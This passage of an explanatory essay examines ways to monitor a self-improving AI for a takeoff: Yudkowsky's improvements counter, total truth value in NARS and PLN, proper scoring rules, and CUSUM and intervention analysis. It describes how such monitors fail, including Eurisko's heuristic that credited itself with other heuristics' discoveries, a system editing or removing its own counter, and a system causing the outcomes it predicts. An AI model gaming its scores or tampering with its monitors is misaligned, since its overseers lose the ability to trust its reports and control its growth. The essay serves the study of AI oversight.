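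He chose these figures for illustration, not from the record of a real system. Eurisko considered about 48 new mathematical concepts per day of running time, although his count would also include much smaller events, such as parameter changes. The ratio to the norm is what matters. The early notice comes after ten ordinary days' worth of improvements, and the slowdown after fifty.

The program compares the count with these limits every time it records an improvement. Yudkowsky rejected an hourly check because a computer can do so much in an hour. His example, a 2 GHz processor, goes through about seven trillion clock cycles. Suppose the system starts at its usual pace and doubles its rate of improvement every five minutes. After an hour it has made about 20,500 improvements, which is enough to trigger the early notice but well below the main limit. By the next hourly check it has made 84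 million. A check at every improvement would have stopped it at 50,000, about six minutes after the first hourly reading. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computing time, so there is no good reason to check less often.

### Counting only what nobody has reviewed

Yudkowsky also described a more general version with no fixed time limit. It counts the improvements made since the programmers last checked the system and approved its condition, which they do by pressing a switch or typing a command. If they do this at the end of every working day, the count for a system that makes 1,000 improvements a day never gets near 50,000, but it builds up if they stop.

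The table shows how unreviewed improvements accumulate in two systems. One makes 1,000 improvements a day, and the other starts at 1,000 a day and doubles its output daily.

| Day | Steady system, total | Doubling system, that day | Doubling system, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
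| 6 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 63,000 |

The steady system takes 10 days to trigger the early notice and 50 days to reach the slowdown. The doubling system triggers the notice on the fourth day and reaches the slowdown, at 50,000 improvements, on the sixth. The 24-hour version of the counter wouldn't slow the doubling system until the seventh day, because the system makes only 32,000 improvements on the sixth.

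This version suits the way people work. If the programmers take two weeks off, an ordinary run produces 14,000 improvements in that time, which is enough to trigger a notice but not a slowdown. The system will slow down while they are away if it averages more than about 3,600 improvements a day, whereas the 24-hour version would not slow it down at any rate below 50,000 a day. The programmers can also let a fast run continue. If the system is making 10,000 improvements an hour and they see nothing wrong, they can prevent a slowdown by approving the improvements at least once every five hours.

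But at that speed they have about a third of a second for each improvement, so their approval can only mean that the system as a whole still looks all right. Eurisko is an example of why such approval might mean little. One of the first heuristics it wrote quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Even though Lenat had built the system and was examining this single rule closely, he couldn't at first see what made it so good. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

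A slower takeoff causes a different problem, because conscientious reviewing can delay the alarm by months. Yudkowsky later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would hold for a takeoff lasting two years as well as for one lasting a week. Suppose the system's daily output doubles every 30 days, or 24 times in about two years. If the programmers approve everything each evening, the early notice comes after about 100 days and the slowdown after about 170, when the system has already made some two million improvements. If they had never pressed the switch, the count would have passed 50,000 on the 34th day, more than four months sooner.

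That is acceptable if the reviewers are watching the trend. Anyone who plotted the daily totals would see them double in the first month, long before any limit applied. The count of unreviewed improvements measures how far the system has changed since a person last checked it, so it is of little use for tracking growth that people are watching and approving. For a more mature AI, Yudkowsky proposed a related comparison, between the AI's own growth and the amount of guidance it had received. An AI that understood why this mattered might notice improvements building up in some obscure part of itself and tell the programmers about them.

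### What the count misses

The counter adds one to its total for each self-improvement, whether it is a parameter adjustment or a redesign of the whole system. Yudkowsky admitted that it would therefore miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of the improvements. Eurisko's development shows how much quality can matter. For years its attempts to alter heuristics produced terrible results, because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code and almost any change broke them. Over six years, Lenat divided these blocks into many specialised slots, doing much of the work by hand, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same methods of alteration then began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics. If a later system reorganised itself in this way, the counter might record a few dozen events on the day that mattered most, and register the effects only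 when the new heuristics began to arrive.

A count that weights each improvement by its value can still be inflated. Eurisko rated its heuristics with a Worth score, and the credit-claiming heuristic had pushed its own score almost to the top. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. An improvements counter would need the same protection. A system that can edit the counter could make the count wrong without intending to deceive, and Yudkowsky expected that an AI might remove his safeguard believing it was a bug.

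The count can also be too high. When Lenat added the Traveller concepts, Eurisko automatically created more than a hundred new entries to keep track of its work on them. It also often "discovered" concepts that were equivalent to ones it already had. A careless programmer might count all of these, and the total would jump whenever the system started on a new subject. Even a correct count mixes different things, because Yudkowsky included discoveries. If the system finds out that small ships do well in Traveller, it knows more about Traveller, but it may be no better at improving itself. (Adding up the strength of everything a system believes, another early proposal, runs into this difficulty more directly.)

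Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the counter would not catch an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. No choice of limit removes this problem, because nobody knows how many improvements separate a primitive system from a dangerous one. A limit of 5,000 would catch more cases, but it would go off after five ordinary days without a review and would still miss an AI that became dangerous after 3,000 improvements.

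### Why build an alarm that is nearly always wrong?

Yudkowsky wrote that the rise that sets off the alarm may "peter out almost immediately". He considered any given alert almost certainly a false alarm of a takeoff, because one jump does not have to lead to another.

Lenat's observations make this very plausible. He described research, by people or machines, as gradually running down, with occasional bursts of discovery. Each burst, often the result of luck, opens up many promising things to try, and these in turn run out. Eurisko behaved like this in Traveller. Its list of things to try grew so long that the program split it off from the list for other games. Days later, the list had shrunk enough for the program to merge it back. A counter would record many such bursts over the life of a project, and perhaps none of them would be a takeoff.

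Yudkowsky still thought every self-improving system should have a takeoff alarm, whether or not anyone intended the system to become a general intelligence. He estimated that the simple version would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort, and it needed no advance in AI research. He also thought most of the false alarms would be useful. Even if a burst of rapid improvement will soon level off, he thought it better for it to happen while the programmers are watching than overnight while they are away, so that they can still recognise their system when they return. Being able to suspend self-improvement would also be useful at other times, for example when the programmers wanted to make several coordinated changes without the program altering itself at the same time.

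This is a good case for an alarm that is easy to build, provided it doesn't go off too often. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of how often an ordinary burst would reach fifty times the normal rate. The programmers would probably investigate each alarm if there were one a year. But if the alarm went off every week and always turned out to be harmless, they would soon be tempted to press the switch without looking, which would reset the count to zero just as it does after a careful review.

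## Total truth value as a measure of what a system knows

An improvements counter records how often a system changes itself, but not how much it knows. Some reasoning systems attach numbers to each belief, usually one for how strongly the belief holds and one for how much evidence supports it. Together these numbers are the belief's truth value. A project could combine the two numbers for each belief and track the total across all beliefs. This would be convenient because the computer already stores the numbers, so nobody would have to write or mark a test. Whether the total would measure knowledge depends on what the numbers mean.

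### How two systems number their beliefs

The AI researcher Pei Wang designed NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) to work with too little knowledge and too little time. It calculates truth values from counts of evidence. If nine of ten observed tomatoes are red, the statement "tomatoes are red" has a frequency of 0.9, which is the share of the evidence that is positive. Its confidence is n/(n + k), where n is the number of pieces of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. Ten tomatoes give a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91.

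The constant k sets how much future evidence to consider. With k at 1, one more tomato would change the frequency to 10/11 (0.91) if it were red and to 9/11 (0.82) if it weren't. The gap between these is 1/11, which equals 1 minus the confidence. So confidence measures how stable the frequency is against new evidence, not the probability that the statement is true. For example, if the system has seen a thousand tomatoes and none was blue, "tomatoes are blue" has a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.999.

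Wang also worked with Goertzel and was a major contributor to *Digital Intuition*, an overview of Goertzel's earlier system, Webmind, that they wrote with colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, describes both NARS and Webmind's successor, Novamente. Goertzel's group developed probabilistic logic networks (PLN) for reasoning in Novamente. PLN uses a similar pair of numbers, strength and confidence. Strength is an estimated probability, such as the probability that something is red given that it is a tomato. Confidence again grows with the amount of evidence as n/(n + k).

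The two methods differ more in how they reason from one belief to another. Suppose a system gives "this tomato is ripe" a strength of 0.9 and "ripe tomatoes are sweet" a strength of 0.9. NARS multiplies them and gives "this tomato is sweet" 0.81. PLN follows probability theory, so it also counts unripe tomatoes that are sweet. If 30 per cent of unripe tomatoes are sweet, the answer is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84. A system with no data on unripe tomatoes has to assume a figure. Goertzel and Wang disagreed for years about which formulas to use, and any total truth value will depend partly on that choice.

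### From 450 to 810

A simple way to define total truth value is to multiply each belief's strength (or frequency) by its confidence and add up the products. A belief then adds much to the total only if it is both strong and well supported.

Suppose a system holds 1,000 beliefs, each with a strength of 0.9 and each resting on a single observation. (One observation can give a strength of 0.9 because NARS accepts partial evidence, such as a tomato that is mostly red.) With k at 1, each belief has a confidence of 1/2 and contributes 0.45, so the total is 450. If the total is 810 the next morning, several quite different changes could explain the increase.

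The system may have made eight new observations for each belief, with the same average result. Each belief now rests on nine observations, which raises its confidence to 9/10 and its contribution to 0.81. The builders would hope for this.

It may instead have counted the same observation nine times, which gives the same arithmetic even though the system has learned nothing. Wang designed NARS to prevent this by giving each input a serial number. Every conclusion has a list of the inputs behind it, and the system doesn't pool the evidence for two conclusions if their lists overlap. The lists have a maximum length, so the system misses some overlaps after a long chain of reasoning. It also can't use the serial numbers to detect that nine websites copied a claim from the same press release.

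The system may also have derived 800 trivial corollaries. If it believes that one village is near another, it can conclude that the second is near the first, with the same strength and confidence. At 0.45 each, 800 such conclusions add 360. Most reasoning steps lose some confidence, but this makes little difference. Suppose the system reasons from "this tomato is red" to "this tomato is coloured", using a rule with strength 1 and confidence 0.99. In NARS the new belief has a confidence of about 0.446, so it would take about 900 corollaries to reach 810.

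Finally, somebody may have changed k. If k falls from 1 to 1/9, a single observation gives a confidence of 0.9 and the total becomes 810 at once. This change can be reasonable, because a small k suits subjects where one observation usually settles the matter, such as whether a city has an airport.

The last possibility is a particular problem for a takeoff alarm. Yudkowsky counted changes to a mind's low-level learning algorithms as strong self-improvement, and the formula for confidence is part of those algorithms. A system capable of the self-improvement that a takeoff requires could therefore also change the scale its builders use to measure it, perhaps for good reasons.

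Of the four explanations, only new observations add evidence about the world, but a system can also learn without new evidence, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem from known axioms. However, a profound theorem adds no more to the total truth value than the fact that the second village is near the first.

Even when the system learns from real evidence, the graph of its total truth value is misleading. Suppose the system makes one new observation a day for each of its 1,000 beliefs, and the strengths stay at 0.9. The total rises by 150 on the first day, from 450 to 600, but by only 10 on the eighth, and it can never reach 900. The graph rises steeply and then flattens, although the evidence arrives at a constant rate. It will rise steeply again whenever the system starts on a new subject.

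### Weighting the beliefs

One possible fix is to give important beliefs more weight. Webmind and Novamente already rated the importance of items in their memory to allocate computing time. But those ratings depend on what the system is doing. Suppose all 1,000 beliefs start with a weight of 1, and the system is then assigned to work in a greenhouse. If the weight of its 100 beliefs about tomatoes rises to 10, the total goes from 450 to 855 before the system has learned anything there.

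The builders could prevent this by making the weights always add up to 1, which turns the total into an average. With equal weights, the average starts at 0.45 and stays there whether the system derives 800 corollaries or learns a thousand useful new facts from one observation each. An average measures how well supported the system's beliefs are, so it is of little use for measuring how much the system knows. It also still rises to 0.81 if the system counts the same observations repeatedly.

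The builders could also multiply each belief's contribution by the share of its past predictions that came true. Corollaries that the system never used would then count for nothing. This is better, but it's often hard to tell which beliefs contributed to a correct prediction. A prediction that a tomato will be ready on Friday might depend on beliefs about the variety, the weather, the soil and the reliability of a thermometer. If all of them get credit, a useless belief can get a high score by being present whenever the system makes good predictions. One of Eurisko's heuristics did much the same by putting its name on other heuristics' discoveries. A belief such as "the greenhouse will still be here tomorrow" can also have a nearly perfect record without being much help.

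### When learning makes the total fall

The total does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. If a system finds 1,000 false claims, each on nine websites, it may give each claim a strength of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. This adds 900 to the total, as much as 1,000 true claims with the same support would.

Finding out that a belief is false can lower the total. Suppose a system believes that a bridge is safe, with a strength of 0.9 and, after one observation, a confidence of 0.5. The belief contributes 0.45 to the total. Nine inspections then all find the bridge unsafe. The strength drops to 0.09 and the confidence rises to 0.91, so the contribution falls to about 0.08. The system now knows far more about the bridge, but its total has gone down. If it had stored the belief as "the bridge is unsafe", the same nine inspections would have raised the contribution from 0.05 to 0.83.

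Adding up the confidences and ignoring the strengths would solve this problem, since the figure for the bridge would rise from 0.5 to 0.91 with either wording. The total would then measure how much evidence the system has processed, and it would still rise when the evidence was false or when the system counted it twice.

The total would still depend on how the system divides its knowledge into statements. If it observes ten tomatoes, nine of them red, it can store one general belief with a strength of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91, which contributes 0.82. Or it can store a separate belief about the colour of each tomato, in which case the nine red ones contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 4.5. The second total is more than five times the first, although the observations are the same.

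This problem matters because general laws are some of the most valuable things a system can learn. Suppose a system has recorded 1,000 positions of a planet, each with a strength of 1 from one observation, for a total truth value of 500. It then discovers the planet's orbit, and can calculate all of those positions and any future ones. The new belief, like any single belief, adds less than 1 to the total. If the system then deletes the old records to save memory, the total falls from 500 to below 1. Yudkowsky expected insights of this sort to be one cause of a sudden takeoff, but on a graph of total truth value, such an insight could look like a severe loss of memory.

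Much useful knowledge doesn't take the form of statements. In June 2002, Goertzel gave mathematical proof and computer programming as examples. Students learn which proof strategies tend to work by reading other people's proofs, and textbooks hardly ever state these strategies. Programmers learn mainly from other people's code, practice and experienced colleagues, and have had limited success putting what they know into words. Goertzel planned for Novamente to learn these skills as procedures. A system could therefore become much better at rewriting programs, including its own code, while the sum over its stated beliefs stayed about the same.

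Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed in that discussion about what a self-improving AI would learn first. Goertzel expected it to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own source code, because he thought programming needed harder reasoning than language did. Yudkowsky expected it to understand code well before language, arguing that an AI can experiment with code quickly and without knowing about an outside world. On either view, a large rise in the total would be a poorly timed sign of takeoff. Goertzel's view implies that the total would shoot up when the AI began to read, perhaps years before any takeoff, while Yudkowsky's implies that a takeoff could begin before the rise, when the AI still had few beliefs about anything except programs.

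### Cyc

Cyc, Lenat's project after Eurisko, is an example of a knowledge base that grew for decades. His staff recorded facts in a formal language, such as that people who die stay dead. They also divided the knowledge into contexts, so that vampires could exist in *Dracula* but not in ordinary life.

Lenat meant the hand-written knowledge to be only a start. People would first supply enough common sense for Cyc to understand ordinary language. Cyc would then read and talk to people to add to its own knowledge, and when it reached the limits of what people knew about a subject, it would run experiments. This was a clear proposal for self-feeding growth, which he called the knowledge pump. In a passage that J. R. copied to a mailing list in *pumping knowledge*, Lenat contrasted his plan with the view that machine intelligence would follow the path of evolution, from artificial insects to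 artificial monkeys to human-level minds.

Cyc grew from about a million rules and assertions in 1994 to about 24.5 million in 2017, which is roughly 15 per cent a year, or a doubling every five years. It doesn't use strengths and confidences like those in NARS. Its developers started with numerical certainty factors but dropped them because the numbers made unrelated statements seem comparable. Most assertions are true by default, meaning true unless there is a reason to think otherwise. If each assertion counted as one strong belief, Cyc's total truth value would have risen more than twentyfold over that period. No takeoff followed, and people continued to do much of the work of extending Cyc.

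Hanson and colleagues also discussed Cyc in their 2008 debate. Hanson admired the project. As he understood it, Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers paid too much attention to the design of AI systems, which learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat therefore thought people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought that anyone as impressed by Eurisko as Yudkowsky was should take its creator's conclusion seriously.

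Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained hardly any knowledge about the world. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random strings and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check simple sets of statements for consistency, but its entry for "tomato" would be a meaningless label linked to other meaningless labels, because the word's meaning comes from the human reading it. Yudkowsky had already argued in 1998 that common-sense knowledge might be important but couldn't take the form of a semantic net, which is a network of labelled concepts and links. He thought Lenat had achieved a big success with one major insight, then failed when he tried to use many smaller ones.

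Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. If someone replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a random string, that person could no longer converse either, so the test would miss the knowledge that makes conversation possible. He accepted that being able to act in other ways too would greatly increase what a system knows and can do.

This is a fair objection to using the test on a system that talks to people. But a person who lost all her words could still pick out a ripe tomato and avoid a hole in the road. Cyc had no such connection to tomatoes or roads, so the renaming would remove nearly everything that tied its statements to the world. Its later history also makes Hanson's reading harder to defend. A supporter can say that Cyc hadn't reached enough knowledge to begin learning for itself, but that reply gets weaker each time its knowledge doubles. Large language models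 have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without starting from a hand-written knowledge base. They count against Lenat's method, though they give some support to the idea that AI systems needed to know vastly more.

Total truth value can't help with this disagreement. If someone ran Yudkowsky's test on a system with 1,000 beliefs and a total of 450, the system would end up with 1,000 beliefs about random strings and the same total.

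### Scoring predictions on unseen questions

Testing a system's beliefs is a better approach than counting them. The builders ask the system questions it hasn't seen, have it give a probability for each possible answer, and score these probabilities once they know the right answers. They have to use a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the system its best expected score when it reports the probabilities it really holds.

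Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a system estimates that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and its score is the probability it reported for whatever happens. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is 0.58. Reporting 1 gives an expected score of 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, avoids this. It is a penalty, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the system's real probability is q and it states p, the penalty it expects is:

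q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest answer of 0.7 and 0.3 for a claim of certainty.

Suppose that 700 of the system's 1,000 beliefs are true and 300 are false, and that the builders test each one with a new yes-or-no question. NARS converts a truth value into an expectation with the formula 0.5 + confidence × (frequency − 0.5), and this expectation can serve as the stated probability. A belief with a frequency of 0.9 from one observation gives 0.7. The table shows the effect of three possible changes.

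| What the system does | Total truth value | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 450 | 0.21 |
| Counts each observation nine times | 810 | 0.24 |
| Derives 800 trivial corollaries | 810 | 0.21 |
| Makes eight new observations for each belief | 594 | 0.02 |

Repeated counting raises the stated probabilities to 0.86 and makes the predictions worse, because only 70 per cent of the beliefs are true. The corollaries don't help with the test questions. The new observations leave the 700 true beliefs at a strength of 0.9 but bring the 300 false ones down to 0.1, so the system can tell them apart and the penalty nearly disappears. These observations are the only real learning in this example, and they produce the smallest rise in total truth value and by far the largest improvement in the score.

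Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, also deals with the problem of dividing knowledge into statements, because splitting a question doesn't change the total penalty as long as the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the right answer. If a system gives a probability of 0.8 that a tomato is ripe, and 0.75 that it is sweet if it is ripe, it should give 0.6 that the tomato is both. If the tomato turns out to be ripe and sweet, the penalty for the combined question is 0.51, and the penalties for the two separate questions are 0.22 and 0.29, which also add up to 0.51.

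The builders still have to choose the questions, and the measured gain depends on their choice. A system that spends the night learning medicine will hardly improve on a geography quiz, while one that reads an atlas may improve a great deal. A broad set of questions reduces this problem, but most will cover subjects the question writers already understand, and a system that becomes far more capable may learn most about other subjects.

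It is also hard to make sure that the system hasn't already seen the questions. If the answers are in text it has read, it may only have to remember them. Questions about future events avoid this problem, but the builders then have to wait for the events, so a question about next year's harvest can't warn them of a takeoff that lasts a week. A system that can act may also be able to influence the results. If it predicts that a server will fail on Tuesday and has access to the server, it could cause the failure itself, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it understood the hardware.

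Prediction is also only part of what makes a system capable. A system might judge almost perfectly whether a proof is correct yet be unable to find one, just as many people can recognise a good chess move they would never have thought of. Builders can see the skills Goertzel described, proving theorems and writing programs, much more clearly by asking for a proof or a program and checking that it works.

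A large, real improvement in prediction could come from a better method of learning or from the same method applied to new text. To find out which, the builders could keep a copy of the system from before the rise. They would give both versions the same hundred pages about an invented subject, such as the animals of an imaginary planet, and score them on new questions about it before and after reading. If both versions improve equally, the system has probably gained knowledge without getting better at learning. If the newer version improves much more, it may have become a better learner, though what it has read about real animals might also be helping.

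## Telling a lasting jump from a temporary run of good performance

Suppose the builders have a measure that works. Every day it scores the system on questions the system hasn't seen, and it has none of the faults that make total truth value misleading. The system usually scores about 100. Its daily scores have a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. One morning it scores 120. The builders still can't tell whether the system has become more capable, because each reading combines three things:

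reading = capability + conditions + noise

Noise is chance variation from one reading to the next, caused, for example, by which questions happened to come up. Conditions are circumstances that affect every reading for as long as they last. They are harder to recognise than noise because they can keep scores high for weeks rather than raise a single score.

The most obvious temporary advantage is spare computing power. If the other users of a computer cluster go on holiday, the system may have twice as long to search for each answer. Its inputs may also become easier, for example if a supplier starts sending neat tables instead of scanned pages. Or the current task may suit its methods unusually well, as set theory suited Lenat's program AM.

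The last condition is luck in how the system divides its attention, which for a program means computing time. If it happens to spend most of its time on a fruitful group of ideas, it will make discoveries quickly until it uses them up, as Eurisko did.

Conditions and capability are not always separate. A system that has learned where to direct its attention will do so again next month, so this skill is part of its capability. A system that directed its attention well by luck probably won't repeat it, though logs of how the two systems spent their time could look identical.

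### The best day of the month

If the builders had decided in advance to look at Monday's score, 120 would be fairly surprising, because only about 2.3 per cent of normally distributed scores are that high by chance. But people usually look at a graph of the whole month and notice its highest point. The chance that at least one of 30 independent scores reaches 120 is about 50 per cent.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for the expected size of the largest of n such readings. Measured in standard deviations above the average, it is approximately:

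(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 30 days this gives 2.04, so the best score of the month should be about 120 even if the system's ability doesn't change. The best score of a year should be about 129. A team that tracks twenty independent measures for a month gets 600 readings, and the highest should be about 131 on the same scale.

If a system that averages 100 scores 120 by luck, its expected score the next day is still 100. Builders who restart the system after the 120 and then see a 98 may conclude that the restart removed whatever had improved it, even though the score would probably have fallen anyway.

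They should first score the system again on new questions, changing nothing else, and leave the score that caught their attention out of the average. The average of four independent new scores has a standard error of 5. If that average is 118, chance is a poor explanation. The system is doing better, but its conditions could still be the reason.

### Step, pulse and slope change

*Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (McLeod and Vingilis, 2005) defines three basic shapes of change, each starting from zero. A step rises to 1 and stays there. A pulse rises to 1 for a single reading and then returns to zero. A ramp is a change in slope, rising to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Temporary good performance often lasts longer than one reading, so "pulse" here also includes longer temporary rises. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez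 Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) includes a temporary change in level among its six examples of possible effects.

The table shows the three shapes without noise. The step adds 10 points, the pulse adds 10 points for ten days, and the slope change adds two more points every day.

| Day after the change begins | Step | Pulse | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 102 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
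| 10 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 20 | 110 | 100 | 140 |
| 30 | 110 | 100 | 160 |

During the first ten days, the step and the pulse are identical. The slope change looks different in the table, but ordinary noise would make it hard to recognise. Its average over those ten days is 111, compared with 110 for the step and the pulse, and the standard error of a ten-day average is about 3. The builders could fit a straight line to the ten scores, but the standard error of its slope would be about 1.1 points a day, so a true slope of 2 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

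Temporary changes can also last much longer than this. *Quasi-Experiments* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes what happened after Iowa ended its state monopoly on liquor sales in July 1985. About 1,200 private shops soon replaced roughly 200 state-owned ones. An early analysis of the next two and a half years found that wine consumption had increased by 93 per cent. Other researchers later extended the data to 1990 and found that sales had returned to their old level after early 1988, while national wine sales showed no matching rise and fall. The increase was partly due to new shops filling their shelves, which they only had to do once.

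An AI system could have a similar period of stocking up. If it gains access to a large library, it may learn quickly for months, then slow down once it has read the most useful books. Even with hundreds of measurements, its builders might make the same mistake as the early analysts in Iowa. Those analysts would have done better to check whether customers were drinking more wine, since shops can't keep filling their shelves forever.

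None of the three shapes is by definition a takeoff. Exponential growth in capability curves upward on an ordinary graph but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so a change to faster exponential growth is a slope change on the logarithmic graph. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the logarithmic graph curves upward too. A step doesn't rule out a takeoff, because the system may need time to turn its first gain into a second.

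### Adding up small deviations

A simple alarm goes off when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 130 or below 70. It works well for large jumps but can take a long time to detect a small, lasting one. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a more sensitive procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For rises, its formula is:

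Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

Here Cᵢ is the running total after reading i, and yᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which that reading exceeds the usual average. The constant k is normally half the size of the shift the builders want to detect. The alarm goes off when Cᵢ exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose they want to detect a rise of one standard deviation, and choose k = 1/2 and h = 5. In points, they subtract 105 from each day's score and add the result to the total, which they reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. The alarm goes off above 50. If the scores are 112, 118, 109, 121, 115 and 108, the daily totals are 7, 20, 24, 40, 50 and 53, so the alarm goes off on the sixth day. A single-reading alarm set at 130 would not have gone off on any of these days.

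Subtracting 105 makes the total tend to fall by 5 points a day while the average is 100, and to rise by 5 points a day if the average rises to 110. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the average number of readings each alarm takes to go off with these settings.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Single-reading alarm | CUSUM |
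|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM catches a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading alarm, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading alarm is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often use both. These figures are for a version of CUSUM that detects both rises and falls. If the builders monitor only for rises, they should get a false alarm about once every 930 readings.

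CUSUM is less helpful for finding when a change began. In the chapter's example, the average of a series of random numbers rises after the seventh reading, and CUSUM detects the rise at the twelfth. But the running total has been above zero since the second reading, so anyone who dated the change from there would place it six readings too early and might blame the wrong software update.

The procedure also can't distinguish a lasting jump from a temporary rise. A ten-day spell of good conditions that adds 10 points to each day's reading will often trigger an alarm, and the running total will fall only after the spell ends. The false-alarm figures assume that readings are independent. If good days tend to follow good days, as they will when conditions last, false alarms will be more frequent.

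If the average is fixed, even a system that keeps improving at the same rate will eventually set off the alarm. The builders need to compare its scores with those expected from the existing trend.

### Comparing readings with a forecast

A simple way to make this comparison is to fit one equation to the readings from before and after a known change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) gave the correct form in a *Corrigendum to* their tutorial:

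Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the reading, T is time, and T₀ is the date of the change. X is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the slope before the change, β₂ is the size of the step at T₀, and β₃ is the change in slope. The original equation had T in place of T − T₀ in the last term. In that version, β₂ does not equal the step at T₀ if the slope also changes. For example, if the slope increases by 2 points a day on day 100 and there is no step, β₂ is −200.

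Box and Tiao (1975) developed intervention analysis, which also models how each reading depends on earlier ones, and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to consumer prices. The method can represent a pulse whose effect fades gradually. If a temporary condition adds 20 points at first and the effect shrinks by 10 per cent a day, 7 points remain after ten days. If it shrinks by only 1 per cent a day, 18 points remain, and with ordinary noise nobody could distinguish the effect from a lasting jump.

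In *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality* (1975), Box and Tiao used a related method. They took 180 monthly ozone readings from Azusa, California, ending in December 1970, just before new emissions standards for cars were due to take effect. They used the pattern in those readings to forecast the next 24 months, then compared the forecast with the actual readings, most of which were lower. After scaling, the squared one-month errors added up to 36, when about 24 would have been normal. Chance would produce a total that high about one time in twenty.

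They then tried to explain the excess. A simple step down accounted for 13.7 of the 36. They also tried an effect that occurred only in summer and doubled in the second year, because most ozone forms in summer and about twice as many cars would meet the standards in the second year. That accounted for 17.0, and adding a step explained only another 2.5. Changing two parameters of the forecasting model, with no step or summer effect, accounted for 14.8. These explanations fit almost equally well, so choosing among them depended as much on knowledge of cars and ozone as on the statistics.

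A statistical model can also produce a very strong result when it assumes the wrong kind of change, such as a temporary one instead of a permanent one. Estima, a statistical software company, models the US stock market's sharp fall in October 1987 both as a permanent change and as a temporary one. In its documentation, it warns users not to be misled by the temporary version's extremely high t-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise. The fall that month was obviously large, but its size doesn't show that it was temporary.

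For this reason, Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the expected shape before looking at the data. Builders can do this when they know what changed and when, as with a hardware upgrade. It's harder with a possible takeoff, because nobody knows when it would begin. If the builders try every possible start date and keep the one with the largest effect, they make the same mistake as picking the best day of the month. A log of every change to the hardware, inputs and software would at least give them a short list of dates to test.

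### The cost of waiting

More readings eventually distinguish a lasting jump from a temporary one, but they can take a long time to collect. McLeod and Vingilis consider a series in which each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the change is a lasting shift in the average of 1.5 standard deviations. With 24 readings from before the change, an analyst needs 23 from after it to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, or only 10 if the old average is already known.

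If an analyst has only 24 readings from before a step, no amount of waiting will give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a step smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations. The old average remains uncertain however precisely the analyst measures the new one, so builders should start keeping records long before they expect any change.

Waiting is especially risky if the quantity the builders are worried about is growing quickly. If it doubles between readings, it grows 1,024-fold over ten more readings and more than eight million-fold over 23. The builders would notice growth this fast sooner on a measure that doubled along with it, but many measures respond much less. Suppose each doubling adds 10 points to the score. Without noise, the CUSUM total in standard deviations would be 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 after the first four readings, so the alarm would go off at the fourth reading, when capability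 had grown 16-fold. If the builders then waited for ten more readings to see whether the rise would last, capability would have grown more than 16,000-fold.

They can mostly avoid this problem by suspending self-improvement when the alarm goes off, as Yudkowsky proposed, and investigating while the system can't change itself. But they will have to do this for many false alarms.

### How likely is a takeoff after an alarm?

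Suppose a takeoff begins in 1 of every 1,000 intervals between readings, and an alarm detects 90 per cent of takeoffs but also goes off in 5 per cent of the other intervals. In 100,000 intervals, there are 100 takeoffs, and the alarm detects 90 of them. It also goes off in 4,995 of the 99,900 intervals without a takeoff. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, so when the alarm goes off, the chance of a takeoff is about 1.8 per cent.

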